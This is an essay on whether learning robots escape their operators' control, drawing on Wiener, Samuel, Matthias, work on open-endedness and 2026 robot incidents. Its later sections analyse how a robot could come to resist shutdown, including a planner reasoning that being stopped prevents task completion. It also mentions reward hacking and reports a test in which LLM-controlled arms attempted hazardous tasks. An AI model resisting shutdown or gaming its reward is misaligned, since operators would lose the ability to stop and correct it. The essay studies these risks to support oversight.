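# When robots that learn become a serious control problem for their operators

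## The question and the terms it needs

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and acts on them through a body. For decades programmers fixed in advance what that body would do, and many factory robots still work this way. A policy is the rule, written or learned, that turns what a robot senses into what it does, and newer robots run on learned policies. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the robot, watches it and stops it when it goes wrong, and need not be its maker. Losing control of a robot means that the operator can no longer do this job.

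People wrote stories about machines escaping their owners long before such machines existed. In Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872), a country bans machinery for fear of what it may become. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which gave science fiction the word "robot", artificial servants rise up and kill most of humanity. Čapek's servants are capable, embodied and angry, so the play doesn't show which of these properties causes the harm.

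The engineering version of the question is whether general learning causes an operator to lose control of a robot that would have stayed manageable if scripted. Answering it requires separating four properties that the usual vocabulary combines: the robot learns, it handles many tasks, it has a body, and it may keep changing after delivery. In *Embodied AI*, a survey of risks and policy, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) concede that the term is partly marketing, and define it as systems that are grounded in the physical world and learn through perception and action. This definition combines having a body with learning. It is clearer to call any AI system embodied if it senses and acts in the physical world through a body it controls, and to ask separately whether it learns.

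### Three robots and one table

Clearing a table, or "bussing", is a common test chore in robotics. In *π0* (2024), which introduced an early general-purpose model from Physical Intelligence, the robot had to put trash in one bin and dishes in another. In a harder version, cutlery lay on top of the trash, objects blocked one another, and some items had not appeared in the training data. The robot in *GR-3 Technical Report* (2025) also had to pack leftover food into a box and drive between the two ends of the workspace, given only the instruction "clean up the dining table". Suppose three robots do this chore in three similar kitchens.

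One of them is scripted. A programmer wrote that the arm visits six places where plates stand, closes the gripper at each, lifts, and carries the plate to the bin. The operator can read all of this beforehand, but the script doesn't show where the plates will actually be. If one stands ten centimetres to the left, the gripper closes on air or knocks it over. In *The Role and Nature of Learning for an Artifact*, a paper on the humanoid robot Cog, then under development at MIT, Bryson classes such behaviour as "provided" learning. It responds to the present surroundings, but past experience has no influence on it, and it never changes over the robot's life. Bryson also points out that a few simple modules can produce complicated behaviour when they act on each other and on the surroundings. So even an operator who knows every rule in the script doesn't quite know everything the robot will do.

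The robot in the next kitchen has a frozen policy. It learned from recorded demonstrations, and then its makers fixed the network's parameters. The operator can't find a line in the network that means "the plate is here", and has to rely on the robot's track record instead. For Gemini Robotics 2, which Google DeepMind released in July 2026, Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2* reports the company's own test figures. A humanoid succeeded in 68.4% of attempts to pick objects from a table, 45.7% of attempts to pick them from the floor, and 44% of attempts to close a trash bag. An operator can plan around these numbers, for instance by having a person close the bags, but can't use them to predict which pick-up will fail or how it will fail. The numbers also hold only for kitchens that resemble the test, and they go out of date quickly. By November, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) had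 announced a successor and claimed that it had better dexterity, reliability and safety.

The robot in the last kitchen starts as a copy of the frozen one but keeps learning, updating itself after each evening's work. On the first day, its operator knows as much as the neighbour does. Two months later, the track record describes a policy that is no longer running. The new policy may well be better, but the operator knows only the starting point, the learning procedure, and whatever limits the builders placed on it. Perlo and colleagues argue that high autonomy combined with continuous learning challenges existing methods of safety testing. This is because a certificate covers only the robot as it was when tested. Researchers are actively working on such robots. *FAN* (2026), a method for continually adapting robot models, cites five other papers from the same year with "continual" or "lifelong"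 learning in their titles.

Commercial practice often falls between the frozen robot and the learning one. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes developers who collect demonstrations, train a model, test it on the robot and use its failures to decide what to record next. Each policy can stay frozen while in use, but the kitchen gets a new one from time to time, and the company that hosts the models can also update the underlying model.

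### How a modern robot is put together

More than one part of such a machine can involve learning. The top layer is usually a planner, a language model that can also interpret images. In Google DeepMind's family of models, this is Gemini Robotics ER 2, which The Decoder's *Google Deepmind unveils Gemini Robotics 2 to power robots of all shapes* describes as a higher-level control system. According to Innovation Post, it breaks a job into steps, talks with people, calls outside tools such as a web search, and hands movement to a lower-level model. It also tracks progress, with mixed success. It placed a task's progress in the correct one of five bands 57.4% of the time and identified when an action should end 91.3% of the time.

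Below the planner is a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe one with about five billion parameters. In simplified notation it is a policy

π(a | o, C; θ)

where o stands for recent camera images and joint positions, C for the context, and a for a short run of future movement commands. The robot carries out some of these commands, looks again and predicts the next run. Training adjusts the parameters θ so that the recorded actions become as probable as possible, given what the cameras showed and what the context was. The context can hold the overall task ("clean the kitchen"), the current subtask ("open the fridge door"), a generated picture of how the scene should look shortly, and labels for speed and quality. Freezing a policy means that θ stays put. The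 behaviour can still vary a great deal, because C varies, and a planner or a human can supply it.

Legged robots need faster control for balance. Figure AI's *Introducing Helix 02* describes three layers for a humanoid: a slow one that reasons about goals, a middle one that issues joint targets 200 times a second, and a bottom one that handles balance and contact 1,000 times a second. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* reports the company's claim that a small network, trained on over 1,000 hours of human movement data, replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code in the bottom layer. It adds that the company gave no error rates or number of attempts, so it is unclear how dependable the network is.

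The last part is the link to the operator, which may be the same connection that links the robot to the model controlling it. Most of the deployments that Physical Intelligence describes ran on models hosted in a data centre, and some had network problems. Google DeepMind also offers a lighter model that runs on the robot itself.

An operator can supervise some of these layers much more easily than others. The planner's subtasks are ordinary sentences, which a person can read and overrule; Ai and colleagues coached their robot through a new task by speaking the steps one at a time. Nobody can supervise the balance layer this way, because it makes a thousand corrections in the second a person might need to react. A readable plan also doesn't guarantee that the robot will carry it out correctly. In the tests in *GR-3 Technical Report*, the older π0 finished the long table task but followed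 instructions poorly, especially in situations unlike its training. That comparison comes from the makers of a competing model, but it points to a real gap between the sentence an operator reads and what the arm does.

### Narrow, general and open-ended learning

A robot's learning is narrow if it serves one task or one setting, and general if the robot can handle tasks nobody trained it for. Generality is a matter of degree, though, and hard to measure. Physical Intelligence's model π0.7 folded T-shirts with an 80% success rate on an industrial two-armed robot for which the company had collected no folding data, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*. The model failed to load a sweet potato into an air fryer without guidance, but succeeded when a person coached it step by step. The developers found only two episodes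 in their own data in which a robot closes an air fryer, but a public dataset they had also used shows a robot arm opening one and putting a bottle inside. The company concedes that with so much training data it can hardly establish which tasks are truly new.

Open-ended learning keeps producing new behaviour with no fixed end point. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) gives the most exact definition, which depends on an observer. A system produces a sequence of products, such as the way a kitchen robot clears the table each week. The observer watches the robot up to week t and then predicts how it will clear the table in week T. The error of that prediction is ℓ(t, T), and E is its average. The system is open-ended for this observer if two conditions hold.

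- Novelty: for every t and every later T there is a still later T′ with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. Whoever stops watching will sooner or later meet a week that is harder to predict than any before it.
- Learnability: for all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]. Watching for longer always improves the prediction.

A television showing random noise fails on novelty, because once the observer has worked out the statistics of the noise, there is nothing more to find. A television that keeps switching to arbitrary new channels fails on learnability, because the earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

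The novelty in the definition means that an operator can't rely on any test record forever, but as long as the system stays learnable, continuing to watch it is useful. Hughes and colleagues warn that as the products grow more complex, people may stop understanding them well enough to oversee the system. It would then no longer count as open-ended for a human observer either.

Generality and open-endedness are separate properties of a learning system. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, as open-ended because it kept finding strategies that were new to experts and that experts could learn from, though it could only play Go. They consider today's foundation models, the large networks trained on broad data, general but not open-ended, because these models are trained on a fixed body of data that an observer could in principle exhaust. They allow that feeding such a model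 ever new context might change this. A system can also stop being open-ended. AdA, an agent trained on billions of task variants in a simulated world, stopped showing much that was new after about a month of training.

The robot in the third kitchen may have neither property. It learns while in use, but perhaps it only gets better at handling one family's plates until it can improve no further. Bryson had a category for an even more limited kind of learning, "required" learning, which adjusts particular parameters in narrow, well-defined ways, as when a robot recalibrates its sensors. A gripper that corrects for its own wear is learning in deployment, but few operators would worry about it.

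### What it means to control a robot

Safety engineers describe control as a feedback loop. A controller sends commands through actuators to a process, sensors report what the process is doing, and the controller compares that report with its own model of the process before sending the next command. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) apply an established method of this type to AI in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*. In their account, a system is safe while it stays within set limits, and leaving them means control has failed somewhere in the loop, which can happen even when every component works as intended. An AI system can be both a controller and a controlled process. The kitchen robot, for example, controls its own arm and is also the process its operator needs to control.

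Operator control has four parts: the operator can see what the robot does, can tell when it is wrong, can intervene in time, and can count on the intervention working. Each part can fail when a robot that drops paper napkins into a waste grinder picks up one with a wedding ring wrapped inside. If the camera shows only the ceiling, the operator can't see what the robot is doing. With a good camera, the operator sees a napkin going into the waste, which looks correct. An operator who knows about the ring may still press stop a second after the grinder has started, or may press it in time but over a network connection that has just dropped.

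A failure at any of these points loses the ring, and the second is the easiest to overlook. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, argued that the power to act is useless without the information on which to act. A working stop button doesn't help an operator who sees no reason to press it. A robot that learns in deployment makes this second failure more likely, because the operator's idea of what is normal for the robot goes out of date.

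### Three grades of losing control

Operators can lose control of robots in very different ways. The grades below sort these by how much the operator can still do. They are a working division, not an established taxonomy.

A fault occurs when a robot fails to do what its policy was meant to do, for example when a wet glass slides out of its gripper. Perlo and colleagues give another example, in which a humanoid sets a full glass of milk on a tilted table.

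In wrong-goal behaviour, a robot competently does something its operator does not want done. The system in *Hi Robot* (2025) cleared away every item on the table by default, but it put a bowl back down when a user said "that's not trash". The robot had not malfunctioned, and one sentence from a person in the room was enough to correct it. With nobody there, it would have cleared the bowl away too.

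Resistance is behaviour by the robot that depends on a coming intervention by the operator and makes that intervention less likely to succeed. A hypothetical example is a robot with a stop button on its back that has learned to turn its back to the wall whenever a person walks towards it. The robot doesn't need to be angry or self-aware. An arm that happens to be in front of the button is a fault rather than resistance, because its position doesn't depend on the intervention.

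Work on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, sets a much higher threshold for loss of control. In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reserve the term for systems that operate outside effective human or automated control when regaining it is very difficult or impossible, as distinct from systems that "merely fail". Barrett and colleagues quote two official definitions. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models defines loss of control as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report of 2025 defines it as general-purpose systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control".

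By these standards the dropped glass is not a loss of control, though a safety engineer could count it as one if it takes the system outside its limits. The bowl would qualify only if nobody could get the robot to stop clearing things away. Resistance comes closest, but even a robot that turns its back to the wall does not qualify if a second person can pull the plug. The Safety Report's definition is also hard to use for the question about robots because it applies only to general-purpose systems. A narrow robot could never meet it, however badly things went, so the link between generality and loss of control would be true by definition, whereas the three grades leave that link open.

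A control problem is serious when the harm is large or hard to undo and the ordinary remedies of stopping, repairing and retraining fail. A robot that still puts spoons in the wrong drawer after three rounds of retraining meets only the second condition, and is a nuisance because the harm is small. Actor, one of the companies working with Physical Intelligence, runs an autonomous wheel loader in Utah that fills dump trucks with no operator inside the machine. If such a loader struck a worker because a hydraulic valve stuck, the accident would be terrible, but an emergency stop and a new valve could deal with the cause. It would become a serious control problem if the stop came too late or did not work, the mechanics found no broken part to replace, and the behaviour came back after retraining. The return of the behaviour is of most concern in a robot that learns in deployment, because its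 policy keeps changing after it has been corrected.

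## Whether learning is what takes control from the operator

The case against learning machines predates nearly all robots that learn. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, argued that machines can go beyond some of their designers' limits, and in doing so may become "both effective and dangerous". Many people at the time believed that a machine can produce only what someone put into it, and concluded that people could always step in and change what it does. Wiener rejected both the belief and the conclusion.

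### Wiener's argument, premise by premise

Wiener's argument has four premises:

1. A learning machine forms its policy from a record of experience.
2. Its makers cannot foresee that policy. They may understand it sooner or later, but perhaps only long after the machine has finished its task.
3. The machine acts faster than people can criticise what it is doing.
4. To prevent a disaster, people need the information that tells them to act, as well as a way of acting.

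It follows that control may fail just when somebody needs it, even if the off switch works.

His main example is a program that plays checkers. A simple game-playing machine scores each possible move by adding up features of the resulting position, such as pieces won or lost and how freely the pieces can move. In the simplest case the score is

V = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

The programmer picks the features f and the weights w, and the machine plays the move with the highest V. Such play seems rigid to a human opponent. A learning machine stops from time to time to review the record of past games and look for the weights that best match the games that were won. It then plays with the new weights, and tricks that used to beat it may stop working. Wiener reports that after 10 to 20 hours of this, checkers machines played markedly better than the people who had programmed them. He concluded that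 they "escape from the completely effective control of the man who has made them".

The word "completely" matters because the beaten programmer keeps some control. He can still switch the machine off, and it still plays legal checkers. But he can no longer judge its play. When a stronger player makes a strange move, a weaker one can't tell whether it is a blunder or something he hasn't understood, so he has no good grounds for interfering. The machine's successes may also mislead him. Wiener noted that the same machines were clumsy in the endgame because they kept to one strategy after most of the pieces had gone.

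Much of the essay, however, doesn't depend on learning. Wiener imagines a bottle factory whose program maximises output. The owner finds out six months too late that he should have stopped production, and goes bankrupt with a huge stock of bottles that nobody will buy. The factory doesn't learn, and six months is plenty of time for a person to step in. Wiener also retells the sorcerer's apprentice, who nearly drowns because an enchanted broom keeps fetching water as he told it to. Wiener advises checking that a machine's purpose is the one people actually want before starting it, if nobody will be able to interrupt it in time. Both stories support this advice, which applies to scripted machines too.

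Wiener's example of a machine that learns to fight a push-button war combines learning with a badly chosen purpose. Nobody could train the machine on real wars, so it would have to learn from war games. If the rules for winning the game didn't match what the country wanted, the machine might win on points with a plan that destroyed the country. A programmer who wrote out every step of a war plan would probably notice a step that did this, but a learning machine can arrive at one without anybody having written or read it. Robots that learn in simulation can make the same error on a smaller scale.

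### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written a checkers program, answered Wiener in *Science* in September 1960. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reprints the core of his answer. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic", Samuel wrote. He argued that a machine has no will and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, only what people put into it comes out. In his view, any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own or follow from them by rules the programmer specified.

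Samuel kept to this view for decades. In *Artificial Intelligence*, he called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man" (Samuel, 1962). Commenting on one of Wiener's earlier papers, he complained of Wiener's "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" (Samuel, 1981). He preferred the Wiener of 1952, who had written that the danger of machines lay in "our own stupidities and shortcomings" and not in any independent will.

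Samuel has a point about one part of the 1960 essay, Wiener's comparison of intelligent machines to slaves. Wiener argued that complete intelligence and complete subservience don't go together, and recalled that clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their Roman masters. But slaves have wishes of their own, and a checkers program has nothing like them. The four premises don't mention a will, though, and all of them could be true of a machine that learned and was fast but had no more will than a thermostat.

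What remains of the dispute is whether a programmer can foresee whatever derives from the programmer's rules. In simplified notation, a learning machine's policy at time T has the parameters

θ_T = L(θ₀, D_T)

where θ₀ stands for the parameters at the start, D_T for all the experience up to time T, and L for the learning rule. Samuel is right that the programmer supplied L and θ₀. To know θ_T in advance, though, the programmer would also need D_T, and would have to work through L with it. Suppose that a checkers program plays only against itself. Then even its experience follows from what the programmer wrote, and the final weights derive from him entirely. He still can't foresee them if he knows no quicker way to find them than to let the machine play for its 10 or 20 hours. So "derived from" doesn't imply "foreseeable by", even in the case most favourable to Samuel.

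Samuel's principle fits less well with a kitchen robot that updates itself every evening. The robot learns from chipped plates, a cat on the counter, and a guest who stacks the bowls upside down, none of which the programmer put in. The principle holds for this robot only if input from the household counts too, and then it no longer offers reassurance to anyone who relies on the programmer.

Programs that don't learn can also surprise their makers, however. A few lines of code can compute the digits of pi, and their author may not know the thousandth digit until the program prints it. But the maker of a script can run it on a test case today and expect the same output from the same input next year. This also holds for a frozen policy, at least if it has no randomness in it. Nobody can tell what the network will do by reading it, but its maker can feed it the same camera image again and get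 the same movement. A robot that learns in deployment can respond differently to the same image later, so its maker can't rely on an earlier test in this way. Samuel's principle is still useful after an accident, because somebody who has kept the starting parameters, the learning rule and the whole record of experience can in principle reconstruct how the robot came to act as it did.

### Control lost in steps

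*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) describes the loss of control as gradual. In Matthias's account, an operating manual transfers control of a device from the maker to the operator by stating what the device will do in normal use. Even a candle has an implied manual. The person who lit it is responsible if it burns the house down during ordinary use, but the manufacturer is responsible if it explodes. A machine that changes its own rules while in use stops matching its manual. Matthias argues that it can then cause harm for which nobody can be blamed, because nobody had enough control over the machine.

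He follows the programmer's changing role through several ways of producing behaviour, each of which takes something away.

| How the behaviour comes about | What the programmer loses | What the programmer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Code written line by line | Nothing | The ability to find and correct any error |
| Rule systems | Control over the order in which the machine applies the rules | Facts and rules that a person can read and correct |
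| Neural networks | A readable record of what the machine has learned | The design of the network, and tests of its behaviour |
| Reinforcement learning (trial and error) during use | The division between training and use | Sometimes a proof that performance will become optimal in the end |
| Programs that write programs | Knowledge of the code itself | Little more than the criterion of success |
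| Mobile agents | Sight of the machine, and prompt news of faults | Whatever the method of programming allows |

Only some of these losses of control come from learning. A rule system can be hard to follow even if a person wrote every rule, and distance can reduce control over a machine that doesn't learn. Matthias describes a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars by remote control. The vehicle falls into a hole because of a sandstorm and a 20-minute signal delay, and Matthias would not blame the technician. Learning during use matters most for the operator. A neural network is unreadable even if it stops learning before use, but a manual could still list what it did in tests. If it keeps learning, it may no longer behave as it did in those tests.

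His example is a group of sixteen lifts in a tower of ninety floors. During a week-long conference on floor 34, the lifts learn to wait there, and afterwards they have to unlearn it. They learn by trial and error, so mistakes are part of the method, and a better programmer could not remove them. A lift might leave an executive waiting for half an hour, causing her to miss an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will eventually reach a minimum, but could not have predicted that wait.

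Matthias also imagines an advanced version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog. Sony's engineers had already run experiments in which AIBO learned new ways of walking. The imagined version learns that galloping saves battery power, then runs into a small child and injures him. Neither the parents nor the manufacturer chose the gallop. In the terms used here, this is wrong-goal behaviour, because the dog gallops competently to save power.

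Matthias argues that statistics don't settle who is responsible, because a fact such as "97% of elevators operate within 1% of their optimal performance" is no guarantee against errors. This is a fair point about blame, but statistics can be enough for control when the worst case is tolerable. A building manager who knows that lifts occasionally leave people waiting can reserve one for urgent trips. The dog's owners are in a worse position, because an injured child is unacceptable however well the dog behaves on average. But if they could limit how fast the dog runs, they too might manage without predicting its behaviour.

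### Open-ended search and the designer's indirect influence

Machines that help to design other machines are now part of the study of open-endedness. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) argue in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* that any search for endlessly new behaviour involves a tension between creativity and control. They separate what the designer wants, what the search actually rewards, and what the resulting agents come to pursue. In ordinary training the reward is nearly always a direct translation of what the designer wants, but in open-ended search it is more of a guess about which pressures will eventually produce something useful. Evolution, the model for this kind of search, rewarded survival and reproduction, yet it produced humans, who use birth control to avoid reproducing. The designer of such a search has limited influence over the results, much as a regulator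 has over an economy.

Even a directed search can find things its designer never thought of. Ecoffet and colleagues mention a robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded for collecting dirt and might learn to puncture its own bag so that it can collect the same dirt forever. A person created the bad incentive, as in Wiener's bottle factory, but the search produced the trick with the bag, which no programmer would have written into a script.

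Ecoffet and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence on whether people can steer open-ended processes is mixed. People bred wolves into dogs, and breeders have produced tame foxes in only 30 generations. But an attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees", and the cane toads that people released in Australia did great damage without solving the problem they were meant to solve. Ecoffet and colleagues leave open whether the tension can be resolved. A later position paper, *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025), goes further and holds that such systems trade control for creativity, and that guidance which worked earlier may stop working, so people have to keep revising it. These arguments rest on analogy and on the structure of the problem. Ecoffet and colleagues also propose measuring the effect by running a search for a fixed time, splitting it into copies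 with different random seeds, and seeing how far apart the copies end up.

Where a robot's open-ended search takes place matters a great deal to its operator. In 2020 Ecoffet and colleagues considered such search in the real world too expensive to be practical, and expected robots to train in simulation first. The operator would then receive a finished policy and could test it and keep it frozen, even though nobody had closely steered the process that produced it. The result of that process may be hard to foresee, but the operator also has trouble controlling the robot only if the search continues after deployment.

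### Limits that work without prediction

An operator can limit a machine's behaviour without predicting it. Wiener, in his checkers example, and Matthias, in his discussion of lifts, both move quickly from "nobody can predict it" to "nobody fully controls it". But a learning lift that may wait at the wrong floor still can't leave its shaft. Predicting a machine means knowing which of its physically possible actions comes next, while safety only requires that none of them is harmful. Learning changes which of these actions the machine uses but doesn't add new ones, so long as the machine can't learn to get around whatever enforces the limit.

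The limit can also lie in the robot's surroundings. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) considers a self-driving car that can't deal safely with pedestrians and cyclists, and suggests giving such cars separate lanes. A fence around a factory robot works in the same way, as would a speed limit in the robot dog's motors that the learning program couldn't access. The dog might still learn to gallop, but only slowly.

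This is the best reply to the claim that learning by itself takes control away, and it works very well for lifts. But a limit prevents only the harms that somebody thought of. The executive missed her meeting even though every lift stayed in its shaft. Limits also get harder to set as a robot takes on more tasks. A general kitchen robot has to reach the knives, the hob and the waste grinder, and a limit that kept it away from all of them would leave it little to do. This difficulty comes from the robot's range of tasks and its strength rather than from learning, since a remote-controlled robot with the same arms would need the same access.

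### Responsiveness to human reasons

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also offer a more philosophical reply, in which control isn't a matter of prediction at all. They developed it for the debate about autonomous weapons, where many governments and campaigners demanded "meaningful human control" without saying exactly what it was. Their account sets two necessary conditions for such control.

- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the relevant facts. If those reasons or facts were different, its behaviour would differ accordingly.
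- Tracing: at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do, and understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

An operator can control a machine without standing next to it or knowing its next movement. A person who pushes a button by reflex whenever a light comes on does not control the machine, even though they are present.

A system can give good results and still fail at tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without fail, but did so by detecting the snow in the background. It would have mistaken a husky in the snow for a wolf. Matthias's dog has a similar defect if it responds to its battery level and would gallop whether or not a child was in the room. In that case, the main problem is what the dog responds to, and nobody having predicted the gallop is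 secondary.

In this sense, learning can even give the operator more control. The scripted arm closes its gripper on the same spot whether or not a plate is there. The learned system in *Hi Robot* changed its behaviour when a user gave it a reason, putting a bowl back after being told that the bowl wasn't trash.

The account is incomplete as an answer for operators, though. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) draws on a distinction between reasons close to an action, such as the intention to brake now, and more distant ones, and points out that a system can follow the close reasons perfectly but fail on the distant ones. For example, a robot told to clear the table might do so flawlessly even though guests are arriving for dinner in ten minutes. The conditions are also hard to put into practice. *Meaningful human control* (2021) treats them as high-level design requirements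 and notes that nobody had yet described the general properties a system needs to meet them in different settings.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also count a system as under human control if it sufficiently follows the relevant reasons of its designers or of legislators, even if it doesn't follow its user's. A car that won't exceed the speed limit can meet this standard even when its driver wants to speed. An operator trying to stop a wheel loader needs more direct control. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* adds that involving a person guarantees little when a system works at a pace and scale far beyond human abilities. This is close to Wiener's third premise. Good tracking doesn't remove the problem, because somebody still has to notice when tracking fails and intervene in time.

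### Accidents with scripted and remotely operated robots

Robots that do not learn have also escaped their operators' control. On 25 January 1979, a worker at Ford's casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan, climbed into a storage rack to fetch parts and was killed when he was struck by a machine that moved castings to and from the shelves on a fixed program. By the usual account, he went in because the system was not retrieving parts properly, and the machine kept working because it had nothing to make it stop for a person in its path. A jury later found the manufacturer, Litton, liable and awarded his family 10 million dollars in damages. The verdict is not a full technical account of the accident, but the death can be explained without supposing that the machine learned.

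The incidents of 2026 are more recent but less informative. In August a humanoid robot fell over during a demonstration at the World Robot Conference in Beijing and lay on its back, thrashing its arms and legs. NDTV's *Robot Malfunctions And Suffers 'Seizure' At China Conference* (2026) reports that several engineers tried to restrain it and seemed to struggle to power it down, and that its remote-control connection had "reportedly" failed. Pulse Nigeria's *Robot runs wild after remote failure at Beijing World Robot Conference* (2026) attributes the behaviour to a technical malfunction rather than to the robot acting independently. This is plausible, but both outlets embed social media posts about the same video, so they aren't two independent sources. Neither names the manufacturer or gives a confirmed cause.

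This robot may still have been running learned software. A person can steer a humanoid by remote control while a learned network keeps it balanced, as the bottom layer of Figure AI's robot does, and neither outlet describes this robot's software. The reports therefore don't show whether learning contributed to the thrashing. The difficulty of switching the robot off is a separate failure, because a lost radio link and a stop button that nobody can reach would cause the same trouble in a robot following a fixed script. Cutting the power can make a standing humanoid fall, but this one was already on the floor.

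On a test run at the same conference, another humanoid picked up too much speed, could not stop or turn, and crashed into a protective barrier, according to *Humanoid robot loses control during the race* (Williams, 2026). The headline says it exploded, but the article describes sparks at waist height and gives no cause.

In October, Unitree's new H2-X lost part of a leg after a failed side flip at a public show in Hangzhou. Global Times' *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo* (2026) reports that the company had not commented. From what is known, this was a fault, and nothing suggests that staff were unable to stop the robot. The fault could matter more in security and emergency rescue, the work Unitree intends this model to do, since the company's video shows it kicking in a car door.

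In September, a humanoid from the Chinese Academy of Sciences kicked a remote control out of an engineer's hand when it was supposed to be imitating human movements. Of the incidents, this one looks most like rebellion. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Kicks Remote from Engineer's Hand During China Test* (2026) says that the robot "seemed to have a malfunction" and reports no established cause. The kick removed a means of control, but it would count as resistance only if it depended on the engineer being about to intervene. One could test this by repeating the trial many times, varying whether the engineer holds the remote or a box of the same size, and whether the engineer is about to press stop. If the robot kicked equally often in every condition, the engineer just happened to be in the way. Nobody has reported such a test, and a single video can't show whether the kick was resistance.

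### Which grades of losing control need learning

Robots can fail whether or not they learn. Hydraulic valves stick, radio links drop, and scripted arms miss the objects they are meant to grasp. Learning can make some faults rarer, since a learned policy may adjust when a plate is ten centimetres to the left of its expected position. It can also introduce new faults when the robot encounters a situation unlike anything in its training.

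Wrong-goal behaviour doesn't need learning either. Wiener's bottle factory is an imaginary case, and the death at Ford is arguably a real one, if the machine did what its program required while a man stood where no person should have been. Learning changes how people can find the mistake beforehand. A careful reader may spot a bad rule in a script, but with a frozen network people have to rely on a test happening to expose the mistake. If the robot learns in deployment, the mistake may not exist yet when they test the robot, so they have to test it again after it changes. The designer of the vacuum cleaner that punctures its own bag chose the wrong reward, but it would have taken learning or some other kind of search to turn that reward into this behaviour.

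Resistance is the grade most closely tied to learning, but a robot can resist without having learned to. A programmer could write a rule that makes a security robot back away from anybody who reaches for it, including a technician who has come to switch it off. The technician could look up that rule and have it removed. If nobody wrote such a rule, a robot might still learn to resist from earlier interruptions, or a planner might calculate, without learning anything new, that a stop would prevent it from finishing its task. The claim that only learning robots escape control is therefore false for faults and wrong-goal behaviour. It may be true for resistance that nobody designed, but only if planning without learning can't also produce it.

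## What a robot needs in order to resist being stopped

A robot needs three things to resist an operator's intervention rather than obstruct it by accident. This list comes from analyzing what resistance means and is not an established test.

- Representation: something inside the robot differs when an intervention is coming. If its sensors and memory are in the same state whether or not a person is reaching for the stop button, it can't react to the person.
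- Means: at least one action available to the robot lowers the chance that the intervention will work.
- Inclination: the robot's policy makes such an action more likely when an intervention is coming.

Let I = 1 if the operator is about to intervene and I = 0 if not, and let z be the robot's internal state. Representation requires P(z | I = 1) ≠ P(z | I = 0). Means requires two available actions, a and b, with the intervention succeeding less often after a than after b. Inclination requires the robot's probability of choosing a, π(a | z), to be higher in the states that go with I = 1. Either a wish to live or an accident of the training data could produce this inclination.

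If a robot's stop button is always hard to reach, the operator will find out in the first hour, but a robot's resistance to being stopped may never show up in testing unless somebody tries to stop it.

In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), Thornley describes the matching design task, which is to build an agent that shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The competence requirement makes this hard, since a robot that never leaves its charger could easily meet the others.

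### From a thermostat to a language model

A thermostat measures the temperature and can turn the heating on or off. If someone opens a window to cool the room, it turns the heating on, so even a very simple machine can work against what a person is trying to do. But it can't resist being switched off. It detects only temperature, which doesn't change when someone reaches for the switch, and nothing it does with the heating would stop them.

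The scripted kitchen arm has better means of resisting, because it is strong enough to knock a hand away from the stop button. However, it carries plates along the same path whether or not a hand is there. It may hit the operator by accident, but it can't be inclined to resist the operator because it has no representation of them.

Suppose another arm has a frozen policy that learned only to clear tables. Its camera shows the operator's hand, so the network could in principle respond by moving the gripper to block the hand. Whether this happens depends on the training. If nobody ever stopped the robot during training, its data contain no link between a hand near the stop button and a table left half cleared. Training in which stops reduced the robot's reward might supply that link, at least for the button and the room it trained with.

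A robot run by a general language model starts with much more of what it needs to resist being stopped. It has been trained on text that describes emergency stops. It can read the label on a button and work out, without ever having been stopped, that a stopped robot won't finish its round. It could resist using its body and any software tools its makers have connected. Whether it would be inclined to resist is still an open question, because developers also train these models to follow instructions, including instructions to stop.

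### General skills and general goals

General learning widens what a robot can represent and do, but doesn't determine how it uses these abilities. A robot with general skills may still lack a general goal, one that it pursues across many situations with no natural stopping point. For example, a household robot that can cook and fold shirts may have no goal beyond its current instruction, in which case it gains nothing by staying on after it has cleared the table. A vacuum cleaner that maximises the dirt it collects has a goal with no stopping point, even though it has few skills.

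Tests of robots controlled by language models support treating skills and goals as separate. Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* describes a test in which the company Robocurve gave three models control of a pair of real arms and asked for hazardous actions, such as putting a power bank into a pot of water. Excluding one task that involved a doll, the two general language models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, attempted the task in 158 of 160 trials. Across all tasks, Astra completed 60 of its 97 attempts and Fable 34 of 80, while MolmoAct2, a different kind of model from the institute Ai2, completed 6 of 71. The language models were more skilled, but they used that skill for goals people gave them, and the problem was that they were too obedient. Fable refused all 20 requests to stab the doll, but that wasn't resistance to being stopped,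 because refusing a task doesn't disable the stop button.

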